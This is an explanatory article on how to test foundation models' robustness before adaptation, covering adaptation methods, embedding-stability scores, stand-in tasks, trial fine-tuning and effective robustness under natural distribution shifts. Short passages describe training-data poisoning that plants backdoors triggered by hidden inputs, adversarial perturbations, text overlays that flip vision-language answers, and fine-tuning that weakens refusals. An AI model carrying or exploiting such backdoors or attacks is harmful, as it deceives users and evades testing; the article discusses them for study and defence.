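# Robustness checks for foundation models before adaptation

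## What foundation models, adaptation and robustness are

A foundation model is a machine-learning model trained on broad, mostly unlabelled data and then adapted, by its developer or others, to many different tasks. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford University introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is incomplete in itself but many systems rest on it. Their examples were BERT and GPT-3, which work on text, and CLIP, which relates images to text. Robustness is, loosely, the ability to keep working when conditions change. A robustness check before adaptation therefore examines the part that many future systems will share, before most of those systems exist.

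### Pretraining

Image classifiers used to learn mainly from pictures that people had labelled by hand, and the cost of labelling limited the supply of data. Self-supervised learning avoids this limit by taking the training signal from the data themselves. The first, large stage of training uses this method and is called pretraining.

A common training exercise for text is predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Suppose a web page contains the sentence "The nurse took the patient's pulse". The model receives the words up to "patient's" and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that comes next in the text. The loss is about 0.7 if that probability was 0.5, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. An optimisation algorithm then slightly changes the model's weights, the adjustable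 numbers inside it, to lower the loss, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. People don't have to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token.

Developers often train image models on a matching task. A program makes two "views" of one photograph, such as two different crops, one with its colours shifted. An encoder, a network that turns an input into a list of numbers called an embedding, processes both views. Training moves the two embeddings closer together and, in the common contrastive version, pushes them away from the embeddings of other photographs. CLIP uses a caption in place of the second view. It has one encoder for images and another for text, and training brings each image's embedding close to that of its caption.

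The choice of training exercise determines some of the changes an encoder will be robust to. If the two views differ in colour, the encoder learns to produce similar embeddings whatever the colour. Bommasani and colleagues note that developers shift colours because they do not expect downstream tasks to depend on them. This is probably harmless for recognising dogs, but it could remove the information needed to grade the redness of a rash.

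The model as it stands at the end of pretraining, before anyone has adapted it, is the base model.

### Adaptation, from the lightest form to the heaviest

Adaptation covers every step that fits a model to a specific task, called the downstream task. Adaptation methods differ in how much of the model they can change.

Prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged. The user writes the task into the input, as an instruction or a few worked examples. With CLIP, the equivalent is to write a short description of each category and choose the one whose embedding is closest to the image's.

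Linear probing also leaves the encoder frozen, but trains a small classifier on its output. The encoder turns each labelled example into an embedding *z*, and the classifier computes a score for each class, *w·z + b*, which is a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers plus a constant. Training adjusts only *w* and *b*, so the classifier cannot recover information about the input that the embedding has lost.

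LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, adapts a model without overwriting its original weights. Much of a language model consists of large weight matrices. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes such a matrix, W₀, and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W₀ + BA. If W₀ is *d* × *k*, then B is *d* × *r* and A is *r* × *k*, where the rank *r* is a small number. A matrix in GPT-3 can measure 12,288 × 12,288, or about 151 million weights. With *r* = 4, B and A together have fewer than 100,000. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the original until training changes it.

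Full fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and continues training on downstream data, with all weights trainable. This produces a complete new set of weights, as large as the original, and the basic method has no constraint that preserves the original features.

Post-training turns a pretrained language model into an assistant or an agent. A base model only continues text, so it may well respond to a question with a list of further questions. Instruction tuning trains the model on requests paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the International AI Safety Report, work to improve capability increasingly focuses on this stage. A model's safety behaviour, meaning its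 tendency to refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful conduct, also comes largely from post-training, so a base model has little refusal behaviour to test.

A model can go through several of these steps. A company may take an assistant that its developer has already post-trained, add a LoRA module for insurance claims and put a long prompt on top. For that company, "before adaptation" means before its own changes, even though its starting model already differs from the base model. The number of altered weights is a poor guide to how much behaviour will change, because a small update to the wrong weights can have a large effect.

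### Robustness as a relation

In *Beyond generalization*, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) define robustness as a relation between a target and a modifier. They argue that calling something simply "robust", as people do with a coffee machine, is too loose for machine learning. Under their definition, a target T is robust to a modifier M if setting M to any value in a stated range (the domain) moves T by a distance of at most α (the tolerance).

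For a model in use, the target is normally its performance on some task. That gives a working definition with four parts: a model, a task, a set of input changes and a measure of loss. The quantity of interest is

*loss on the task with the changes − loss on the task without them*

and the model counts as robust, in that one respect, if the difference stays within the tolerance. Leave out any of the four parts and nobody can check the claim. Network scientists hit the same problem: *Structural Robustness and Vulnerability of Networks* (2024) starts from a definition by Alderson and Doyle that puts square brackets around the property, the system and the set of perturbations, as blanks for the researcher to fill in.

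Whether a model counts as robust depends on how one fills them in. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) separates "robustness of what" from "robustness to what", and illustrates the first with two video systems. A filter that selects safe videos for children should let nothing harmful through, even if it hides some acceptable videos. A shoplifting detector may raise false alarms as long as it misses few thefts. If a change in lighting caused more false alarms but no missed thefts, the shop might still find the detector acceptable, but a loss that counted all errors equally would hide this. Tolerance also varies with the application, and Freiesleben and Grote would allow much less drift in a model that supports clinical decisions than in one that catches emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

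A foundation model's robustness is hard to test before adaptation because the model does not yet have a specific task. In linear probing, for example, suppose a change to the input, such as blur, moves the embedding by *δ*. The classifier's score then moves by *w·δ*, where *w* is different for every task, so the same movement can leave one classifier's scores unchanged and ruin another's. A tester who has no task must therefore either borrow stand-in tasks or measure the movement of the embedding directly, with metrics that need careful interpretation. An encoder that gave every input the same embedding would be perfectly stable but useless. A small drop in accuracy can mislead in a similar way. A classifier that falls from 55% to 54% accuracy has lost less than one that falls from 95% to 85%, but few people would prefer it.

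### Four kinds of change

The "set of input changes" also needs sorting out, since researchers study several quite different things under the name of robustness.

Average-case change, usually called distribution shift, occurs when the data a model encounters in use differ from its training data, without an adversary causing the difference. In *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, Hornischer (2026) gives the example of a model trained on patient data from a few hospitals and then used at many. Performance under such a shift is measured by the average loss on the new data. Foundation models add a complication because they have two sets of training data. Bommasani and colleagues describe a poverty-mapping model that is pretrained on unlabelled satellite images from around the world, learns the task from labelled examples in Nigeria, and then has to work in Malawi. For this task, data from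 the same source as the labelled Nigerian examples are in-distribution, and the Malawian data are out-of-distribution. But pretraining may have included many images of Malawi, and much of the hope that pretraining improves robustness rests on cases like this.

In worst-case change, someone picks the alteration that does the most damage. Freiesleben and Grote mention noise, too faint for a person to see, that makes a model classify moles as malignant tumours with high confidence. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation, and to test for it, the tester looks for the maximum loss over the permitted changes instead of the average. The maximum can be high even when the average is low. If one alteration in ten thousand flips the diagnosis, it barely changes the average loss, but an attacker needs only that one alteration.

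Corrupted data affect a model during training, so it can misbehave later even on ordinary inputs. In an example from Bommasani and colleagues, an attacker plants malicious files in public code, and a code-completion system trained on this code then suggests insecure lines to programmers. Other attacks of this type leave a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so testing without the trigger will not reveal it.

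Later changes to the weights come from adaptation itself. A company might fine-tune an assistant on its customer-service transcripts and find that it unintentionally refuses fewer harmful requests, even though the requests are the same as before. Strictly, neither this case nor poisoned data involves a change to the input, but the relation still holds if the training data or the weights take the input's place. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey, defines robustness this broadly, as the difference in a system's correctness after a perturbation to any component, including the data and the learning program.

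### Why one weakness can recur in many products

The worry about shared flaws goes back to the Stanford report that introduced the term "foundation model". Bommasani and colleagues argued that adapted models inherit the foundation model's defects, which makes the foundation model a single point of failure. They compared its role in security to that of an operating system, because many applications depend on it and an attacker who finds one vulnerability can try it on all of them.

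With LoRA, a hundred modules for a hundred tasks can all run on the same frozen weights, so if those weights handle an input badly, every module receives a damaged version of it. By 2023, according to *S-LoRA* (2023), people had made hundreds of thousands of such modules for language and image-generation models. Pretraining is also so expensive that a foundation model has to serve many uses to pay for itself, as *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) points out. Ten companies that each trained their own model on their own data would tend to make different mistakes, but if they share one model, they can all fail on the same inputs and the same people.

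Bommasani and colleagues give an example of how such a weakness might surface in a task far from its origin. Because CLIP learned from images together with text, written words inside a picture affect its image embeddings. If a face-recognition system used those embeddings, people might be able to evade it by wearing clothes with printed text. A driving system with a similar weakness might mistake the word "green" on a billboard for a green light. Since neither task has anything to do with reading, the developers would have no obvious reason to test for this weakness.

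In 2021, however, the claim that adapted models "inherit" flaws was more a well-argued warning than a measured pattern. The same report allows that a filter or rule in the finished product can limit the effects of a flaw in the underlying model. It also allows that good properties might pass down, so that one well-defended foundation model would protect everything built on it. Adaptation can also repair a weakness or introduce a new one. The value of a check before adaptation depends on how often each of these happens, which has to be measured and differs between kinds of model.

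### Who can test, and when

One organisation may collect the data, pretrain the model, adapt it and run the product, but often several organisations share the work, and each can see something hidden from the others.

Before release, the developer has the best access to the model but knows the least about how it will be used. It can search the training data for poisoned examples. It also has the weights, which make it much easier to look for worst-case inputs, and it can still change the training if it finds a problem. Because developers don't have the downstream task to test on, Bommasani and colleagues suggest that they measure performance on a representative set of stand-in tasks and publish the results, much as suppliers of metals and plastics publish data sheets for materials whose final use they do not control.

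Unlike the developer, an adopter choosing between models knows the task and usually has some data of its own, perhaps including difficult cases such as data from an unusual hospital or an old scanner. It rarely sees the training data. If it can download the weights, it can rerun most of the developer's other tests. If the developer offers only an interface that returns outputs, the adopter can do little more than try inputs. It can also run a trial adaptation, which means adapting a copy of the model to its task and testing the result before committing to the model. The law may require the developer or the adopter to do some of this testing.

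The adopter can test the actual system, with its prompts, filters and final weights, only after adaptation. An error found at this stage could come from the base model, the developer's post-training or the adopter's own fine-tuning. The adopter is much more likely to identify the source if it ran the same test on the model before changing it. If the fault was already there, the adopter may have to work around it, switch models or ask the developer to fix it, and other companies that use the model may have the same fault without knowing it.

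## How to test a model that has no task yet

Testing a base model's robustness seems impossible until somebody adapts the model, because robustness is relative to a task and a base model has no fixed task. Without a task, there is no performance for a blurred photograph or a misspelt sentence to reduce.

Bommasani and colleagues noted that evaluating a model before it has a task is difficult in general, not just for robustness. A tester can use the model's pretraining task instead. For a language model, this means measuring perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on clean text and then on damaged text. Bommasani and colleagues had two objections to relying on such measures. Pretraining tasks differ between models, so GPT-3 and CLIP can't be compared on a common scale. Also, few people care about perplexity for its own sake, so it is useful only if it tracks something they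 do care about.

Freiesleben and Grote's definition of robustness requires a target, but the target can be the embedding instead of task performance. A tester can also use tasks borrowed from elsewhere, either running the model as it is or adapting a copy first. In each case, the tester measures a proxy for how some future product will behave. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that predictive validity, meaning how well a measure predicts downstream results, may be the central criterion for direct measures of a foundation model. It is a reasonable standard for borrowed tasks too.

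### Measuring how far the embeddings move

*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) develops the embedding approach in detail for image encoders. Common perturbations are ordinary changes to an image that are not chosen to cause an error. Following the ImageNet-C benchmark, the study used nine: JPEG compression, brightness, contrast, Gaussian noise, fog, frost, and defocus, elastic and glass blur. ImageNet-C covers 75 visual corruptions, according to *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025).

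The procedure needs no labels. The tester takes one image, applies one perturbation at several strengths, and runs every version through the encoder. For JPEG compression, the quality setting ranged from 30 to 70. The encoders scale each embedding to length 1, so the embeddings lie on a sphere of radius 1, and the tester measures how widely they spread. The measured spread had nearly leveled off with five evenly spaced strengths, but it took about twenty strengths to level off when they were picked at random.

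Liu and colleagues required five properties of any score for this spread:

- The score lies between 0 and 1, and a higher score means less robustness.
- Widening the range of strengths never lowers the score.
- The score is 0 if every altered version has the same embedding as the original.
- The score is 1 if some of the embeddings cancel out, so that they sum to zero.
- Rotating all the embeddings together does not change the score.

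The last property makes sense because a linear classifier could rotate its weights to match without losing accuracy. The second means that the score depends on the range of strengths, so an encoder's frost score can exceed its JPEG score simply because the tester chose severe frost and mild compression.

They compared three candidate scores. Write *zᵢ* for the embedding of the *i*-th version of the image:

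*cosine score = (1 − the smallest cos(zᵢ, zⱼ) over all pairs) / 2*

*Euclidean score = (the largest ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ over all pairs) / 2*

*DivergenceRadius = the smallest r such that, for some centre c, ‖zᵢ − c‖ ≤ r for every i*

DivergenceRadius is thus the radius of the smallest ball that encloses all the embeddings.

Suppose an image has three versions whose embeddings have length 1 and lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. They sum to zero, so the fourth property requires a score of 1. The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, which gives a cosine score of (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. Each pair of points is √3 apart, so the Euclidean score is √3/2, or about 0.866. For any set of embeddings of length 1, the Euclidean score is the square root of the cosine score, so the two carry the same information. Only DivergenceRadius gives 1. Because the embeddings sum to zero, their average squared distance from any centre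 *c* is 1 + ‖*c*‖², so at least one of them is at a distance of 1 or more from *c*. A ball of radius 1 around the origin contains all three.

The scores can differ more in higher dimensions. Eleven embeddings spread evenly through ten dimensions have a cosine of −0.1 between every pair, so the cosine score is only 0.55, while the radius is still 1. But the radius of any set of embeddings is between 1 and about 1.41 times the Euclidean score, so the choice of metric rarely matters much. None of the real encoders came near the worst case, and Liu and colleagues reached the same findings with each score.

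### What the scores showed

The six encoders were four versions of CLIP and two of DINOv2, a family from Meta that learns from images without captions. Two of the CLIP encoders were ResNets, which apply small local filters across the image, and the rest were vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and relate them to one another. Among CLIP encoders of similar size, the transformers had lower scores than the ResNets for every perturbation and dataset.

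The pretraining method had no such consistent effect. Under JPEG compression, the average DivergenceRadius on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, was 0.084 for CLIP ViT-L/14 and 0.038 for the DINOv2 encoder of the same design and size. Under defocus blur the order reversed, with 0.108 for CLIP and 0.146 for DINOv2. Larger models were generally less robust than smaller ones in CLIP but more robust in DINOv2, so larger encoders are not always more robust. The comparison covers only two pairs of CLIP models and one pair of DINOv2 models, and the families differ in training data as well as method, so it is weak evidence about why the effect of size differed.

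Liu and colleagues conclude that these encoders generally lack robustness. This conclusion is partly a judgement, because the scale has no threshold for "robust". A radius of 0.084 corresponds to an angle of about ten degrees between two embeddings. Whether ten degrees is a lot depends on how far apart the encoder's embeddings of unrelated photographs are, and comparing raw scores between encoders doesn't account for this.

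To connect the scores to tasks, Liu and colleagues tested two classifiers on ImageNet and on Food101, a set of food photographs. One used CLIP ViT-L/14 zero-shot, meaning that it matched images to written category names without further training. The other was a linear probe on DINOv2 ViT-g/14. Their accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Perturbation | ImageNet, CLIP zero-shot | ImageNet, DINOv2 linear probe | Food101, CLIP zero-shot | Food101, DINOv2 linear probe |
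| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68.4 | 86.6 | 92.0 | 94.1 |
| JPEG compression | 65.1 | 84.6 | 87.4 | 91.2 |
| Brightness | 66.3 | 85.7 | 88.4 | 90.8 |
| Contrast | 67.3 | 86.4 | 90.9 | 91.8 |
| Defocus blur | 60.1 | 82.2 | 81.7 | 87.0 |
| Elastic blur | 63.5 | 85.0 | 87.2 | 89.6 |
| Fog | 66.0 | 86.1 | 88.3 | 90.9 |
| Frost | 61.4 | 83.6 | 79.3 | 85.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 66.0 | 85.7 | 86.6 | 89.7 |
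| Glass blur | 59.0 | 82.9 | 82.9 | 87.3 |

Glass blur lowered the zero-shot ImageNet classifier's score the most, by 9.4 points. Frost lowered the Food101 linear probe's score by 9.1 points, according to the paper's table, although its text gives 3.3. The CLIP and DINOv2 columns differ in both encoder and classifier, so comparing them does not show that linear probing is more robust.

Perturbations that spread the embeddings more also reduce accuracy more. Across the nine perturbations, the correlation between average DivergenceRadius and average loss of accuracy was between 0.89 and 0.94, depending on the classifier and dataset. Images with a larger radius also had lower accuracy on their altered versions, and the relationship was roughly linear. When Liu and colleagues fitted a line to half of the test images, it predicted accuracy on the other half with small errors.

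The scores have predictive validity, but it is limited. Fitting the line takes labelled images from the downstream task, which a tester doesn't have before the task exists. Without them, the tester can say that defocus blur will probably hurt performance more than a change of contrast, but not how many points performance will drop. Each line also describes only one encoder with one classifier, so the experiment does not establish that the encoder with the lower score will make the more robust product. A developer can still use the scores to find an encoder's weak spots.

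### Why stable embeddings and stable answers can come apart

Some simple algebra shows why the link exists and why it is loose. A linear classifier picks class *y* over class *j* because *y* has the higher score. If the embedding moves by *δ*, the gap between the two scores changes by (*w_y* − *w_j*)·*δ*, which cannot exceed ‖*w_y* − *w_j*‖ × ‖*δ*‖. So the prediction stays the same as long as, for every other class *j*,

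*‖δ‖ < (score of y − score of j) / ‖w_y − w_j‖*

A change to the input cannot alter a linear classifier's prediction if it moves the model's representation by less than a certain distance. For each competing class, that distance is the gap between its score and the predicted class's score, divided by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. With a gap of 2 and a weight difference of length 5, for example, any movement shorter than 0.4 is harmless. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) proved this condition and a similar bound on the classifier's loss in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*.

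A small movement guarantees a stable answer, but a large one may also leave the answer unchanged if it points in a direction that the classifier ignores. Nern and colleagues tested the condition with adversarial perturbations on an encoder whose only adaptation was a linear probe for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten categories. Only 13.4% of images met the condition, and all of those withstood the attack. The classifier still got 42.2% of the attacked images right, so most of its correct answers were on images that did not meet the condition.

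The right-hand side of the condition also depends entirely on the classifier. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse et al., 2026) tested three bird-species classifiers on the same frozen CLIP encoder. Each classifier turned the embedding into scores for concepts that a person can inspect, then chose a species from those scores. Under the harshest corruptions, the average cosine similarity between clean and corrupted embeddings was 0.73 for all three because they shared an encoder. Their accuracy fell from between 75% and 78% to 16%, 23% and 29%, differences that nobody could have predicted from the encoder alone. The classifier that fell to 16% divided its concept scores by their normal spread, which was only about 0.00001 on ImageNet, so even tiny shifts became large.

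In vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, the internal embeddings can move a lot while the answer stays the same. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, overlaid text such as "Answer is X" on pictures. In their main experiment, on the small model Qwen3-VL-2B, this changed the answer in 19.2% of trials. The overlays also moved the embeddings much more than shifting the picture or removing its edges did. In the smallest model, this movement could approach the usual distance between unrelated images, even when the answer didn't change. Wani and colleagues treat such movement as hidden instability that could cause failures later. But it might be harmless movement in directions that don't affect the answer, and we can't tell which from an unchanged answer alone.

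Other measures of stability may be unrelated to robustness. *Geometric Stability* (2026) examines a score, computed only from clean images, for how consistent an encoder's representation is across different subsets of its features. It found no consistent association between that score and the embeddings' robustness on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A tester who wants to measure robustness to blur therefore needs to use blurred images.

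### The encoder that never moves

An encoder that gives every input the same embedding scores a perfect 0 on all three metrics, as the third property requires. But any classifier on top of it must give every image the same answer, so its accuracy would be 0.1% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories with equal numbers of test images.

Developers can come close to building this encoder by accident. Liu and colleagues tried to make CLIP more robust by fine-tuning it with two goals. The first was to keep the embedding of an altered image close to that of the original, and the second was to keep the embeddings of clean images close to those of the old encoder. A weight, *λ*, set the importance of the second goal. With *λ* = 1, the average DivergenceRadius was 0.06 and zero-shot accuracy on clean ImageNet images was 67.99%, almost unchanged. With *λ* = 0, which rewarded stability alone, the radius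 fell to 0.01, the best stability score of the encoders compared, but accuracy fell to 0.16%.

A stability score should therefore be paired with a measure of whether different images still get different embeddings. Contrastive pretraining already balances these two goals. *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (2020) splits the contrastive loss into two terms. The first rewards similar embeddings for views of the same image, so an encoder that gives every image the same embedding can minimise it, but the second rewards embeddings that spread evenly over the sphere. A tester can apply the same idea by comparing how far blur moves an image's embedding with the distance between embeddings of unrelated images, as Wani and colleagues did.

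Spread is also insufficient, because an encoder could clearly separate medical images by the scanner that took them and still lose the signs of disease. To detect this, the tester needs some knowledge of which differences matter. The robustness index for pathology models adds that knowledge, but it is already part of a task.

A robustness score measured before adaptation may no longer apply if the adopter fully fine-tunes the encoder, because fine-tuning replaces the encoder that was tested. Nern and colleagues found this with adversarial perturbations. For an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-100, the average worst-case movement on CIFAR-10 images was 0.98, and a linear probe classified 42.2% of attacked images correctly. After full fine-tuning, the movement was 8.93 and accuracy under attack was 3.9%. The opposite happened with an encoder pretrained on ImageNet and tested on pictures of clothing.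 Full fine-tuning reduced its movement from 53.2 to 9.0 and raised its accuracy under attack from 0% to 63.5%. The score before adaptation therefore did not predict robustness after full fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues kept the encoder frozen in all their downstream tests, for both classification and depth estimation, so their experiments give no reason to expect DivergenceRadius to do better.

### Borrowing a task

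The developer can test the model on several stand-in tasks that have right and wrong answers. For each task, they prompt the model or train a small classifier, then compare accuracy on clean and altered data. The result is easier to interpret than a radius, and a constant encoder fails immediately. But the developer then has to argue that results on these tasks carry over to an unknown one. Bommasani and colleagues add that it is hard to tell how much of the result is due to the foundation model, because a poor score might come from a badly trained classifier.

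Robustness on one task is a more reliable guide to robustness on another when the encoder stays frozen. In *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Yamada and Otani (2022) tested ResNets whose developers had trained them on altered images to make them robust to corrupted ImageNet pictures. These were older models that had learned from labels, but the problem is the same. With the pretrained part frozen, the benefit carried over to detecting objects in photographs. Noise reduced detection performance by 36% for an ordinary ResNet and by 16% for the best of the robust ones. But when Yamada and Otani fine-tuned all the weights on CIFAR-10, the ordinary ResNet was the most robust, so choosing a model by its score on corrupted ImageNet would have been a mistake.

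In the fully fine-tuned detection tests, a vision transformer with no special robustness training did best. Yamada and Otani suspected that fine-tuning can erase robustness that training has stored in the weights, but not robustness that comes from the architecture. If they are right, robustness measured in a stand-in test is more likely to survive fine-tuning when it comes from the architecture, but readers can't tell where it came from by looking at the score alone.

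Evidence from language models suggests that measurements taken before fine-tuning are poor predictors of results afterwards, though it concerns performance more than robustness. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) made 50 variants of a one-billion-parameter model by changing its pretraining objective and data. They fine-tuned each variant and checked whether earlier measurements predicted which of two variants would perform better. Choosing the one with lower perplexity was wrong more than 60% of the time, which is worse than chance. The best single indicators were wrong for about 30% of pairs, and a classifier that combined several indicators was wrong for about 25%.

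How closely a stand-in task resembled the final task was a poor guide to how well it worked. Zeng and colleagues tried to predict which model would be better at answering questions from memory after fine-tuning. Testing the untuned models on the same question sets, with a few worked examples in the prompt, picked the better model only 47% of the time. Testing them on questions they could answer with the help of retrieved documents raised this to 70%. If a test on the same questions can mislead about accuracy, there is little reason to trust an untested stand-in for robustness, which also depends on an unknown change in the data.

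### Trial adaptation

In a trial adaptation, the tester trains a copy of the model before release or adoption, using the same method as the real project, such as LoRA. The tester then measures the copy on clean and altered data, along with the original if it can already do the task. A linear probe takes the least compute, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Trial adaptation is most useful when the project will change the weights, because measurements of the original are then an unreliable guide to the adapted model.

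An adopter can nearly solve this problem by fine-tuning each candidate on the actual task before testing it. A developer still has to use stand-in tasks, but can at least give every candidate the same preparation. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned 61 language models separately on each of 24 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings with those of the unadapted models. Fine-tuning raised the average agreement between benchmarks, measured by Kendall's τ, from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks went from ranking about 76% of pairs of models in the same order to about 88%. This is probably because some models had already seen material similar to the tests during training, and equal preparation removed much of their advantage.

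The same experiments found that a base model's perplexity before fine-tuning did predict its performance afterwards. This seems to contradict Zeng and colleagues, but they held size constant and varied the training objective, whereas the 61 models in these experiments ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Some of Zeng and colleagues' models were also trained to fill in gaps instead of predicting the next token, so ordinary perplexity probably underestimated them. Perplexity can separate a large model from a small one and still be a poor guide to choosing between two models of the same size, which is often the choice that a developer or adopter faces.

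Neither study measured robustness. A consistent ranking by accuracy after fine-tuning is weak evidence of which model will perform best on blurred scans or misspelt questions. The trial has to include altered data to test that, as in ImageNet-RIB, which fine-tunes image models on one dataset and tests them on others.

A trial adaptation tests only one of the many ways a model might be adapted. A different learning rate, dataset or number of training steps can produce a different model, and a developer who releases weights cannot test everything that thousands of adopters will do. Each trial is expensive for a large model, and an adopter with access only to a model's outputs cannot fine-tune a copy unless the provider offers that service. Developers can still choose some trials for the harm they might reveal. In malicious fine-tuning tests, for example, they deliberately train a copy to behave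 badly before anyone else can.

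## Robustness to natural changes in the data

A trial adaptation can reveal a lack of robustness only if the tester has data with suitable changes. Blurring photographs with a program is easy, but the changes a product encounters often come from a new camera, a different country or a different way of collecting pictures. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call a shift natural if the test images are unmodified, and synthetic if the test was made by altering existing images. They ran 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions. Among the models with special robustness training or extra data, the correlation between robustness to image corruptions and robustness to a natural shift was only 0.24. The common perturbations used to test embeddings therefore cannot replace natural test data.

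Five test sets, all built around ImageNet's categories, supply most of the evidence on natural shifts:

- ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs that its makers collected in nearly the same way as the original test set.
- ObjectNet shows objects against random backgrounds, from unusual viewpoints and in odd positions.
- ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches.
- ImageNet-R contains renditions, such as paintings, cartoons and sculptures.
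- ImageNet-A contains unmodified photographs that a ResNet-50 classifier got wrong.

### Effective and relative robustness

Models that score higher on ordinary ImageNet images usually score higher on these test sets too. So if a new model does better on sketches, it may be more robust, or it may just be a better classifier. Taori and colleagues separate the two with a quantity they call effective robustness:

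*ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))*

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model *f* on the standard test set, acc₂ is its accuracy under the shift, and β is the accuracy under shift that one would expect from an ordinary model with the same acc₁. To find β, they fitted a line to 78 models trained on ImageNet without any special robustness method. The line is straight on the logit scale:

*logit(β(x)) = w·logit(x) + b, where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))*

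The fraction *x* / (1 − *x*) is the odds of a correct answer. Going from 50% to 60% accuracy multiplies the odds by 1.5, while going from 90% to 95% more than doubles them. Unlike a line through the raw percentages, a line on this scale cannot predict an accuracy above 100%. It also fits well, with an *r*² of 1.00 for ImageNet-V2 and 0.95 for ObjectNet.

Suppose the line has *w* = 1 and *b* = −0.69, which halves the odds. Model A gets 80% on the standard test and 75% under the shift. Its standard odds are 4, so the line predicts odds of 2, or 66.7%, and its effective robustness is +8.3 points. Model B gets 90% on the standard test and 76% under the shift. Its standard odds are 9, so the line predicts odds of 4.5, or 81.8%, and its effective robustness is −5.8 points, even though it is slightly more accurate than A under the shift.

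Now suppose that A is what came out when somebody applied a robustness method to B. Effective robustness went up by 14 points, but the model got worse on both test sets. Relative robustness catches this, because it compares the model with its own earlier version:

*τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)*

In the example, the relative robustness τ is 75 − 76, or −1 point. Real models can also have positive effective robustness but negative relative robustness. On a test of small changes between video frames, Taori and colleagues found that models trained against adversarial perturbations had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 models among them had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. A useful method should score above zero on both measures.

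Mixing random guesses into a good model's answers can also raise its effective robustness while making it less accurate. A classifier that guesses at random loses no accuracy under a shift, so adding its guesses can move the model above the line.

Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, defines "effective robustness" differently, as accuracy under shift divided by standard accuracy. In his experiments on small vision transformers, this ratio rose with longer training, but effective robustness under the older definition trended downward. Anyone who reports effective robustness therefore has to give the formula.

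A single line doesn't always fit the results. ImageNet-A contains only pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong, so weaker models score close to chance on it, while for stronger models each extra point on ImageNet brings at least eight on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues had to use a two-piece linear fit for this test set. They describe a similar case in language, where the best model scored 59% on Swag, a common-sense test filtered in the same way, and BERT scored 86% two months later. Filtering against one model can produce a test that is hard mainly for that model and others of its time.

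### Why CLIP seemed to break the pattern

By 2020, most robustness methods had failed to make models more accurate under natural shifts than their standard test accuracy predicted. Only training on much more data helped across several shifts, and it didn't help reliably. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images was 0.23 percentage points less accurate on ImageNet-V2 than predicted (an effective robustness of −0.23).

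In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, which lost about 6 points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, compared with about 12 for most ImageNet models. It also did far better on sketches and renditions than the line predicted. Learning from captions instead of category labels may have made CLIP's representations more robust, but CLIP also differed from earlier models in several other ways. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tries to separate five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, where the images came from, captions during training, written prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss.

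To isolate the effect of captions, they needed the same images with both captions and labels. Much of ImageNet came from the photo site Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of its training images. They trained one set of models on these captions, using CLIP's method, and another on the category labels. Both sets fell on roughly the same line, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

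Fang and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, keeping CLIP's kind of data but removing nearly all the language. They used 15 million captioned Flickr pictures from the YFCC collection. They took an encoder trained on the pictures alone and fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 1.7 million pictures whose captions named exactly one ImageNet category. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under shift. A CLIP model trained with all the captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two models had similar effective robustness.

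The other candidate explanations did no better. Varying the prompts changed effective robustness only as much as mixing in random guesses would. Contrastive training on ImageNet pictures gave little or no effective robustness, and earlier work had shown that shrinking a training set at random lowers accuracy without moving a model off its line. The source of the images was the only explanation left. The models in the caption experiment were weak, reaching at most 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet when trained on the captions alone, so the result applies to full-sized CLIP only if the lines continue at higher accuracies. The two experiments still support each other, but they don't explain which property of web images makes models more robust.

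### In-distribution for which model?

Measuring effective robustness requires a standard test set. ImageNet is the easy choice for models trained on ImageNet, but CLIP was not. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023), Shi, Carlini and colleagues showed that changing the standard test set can reverse which models appear more robust.

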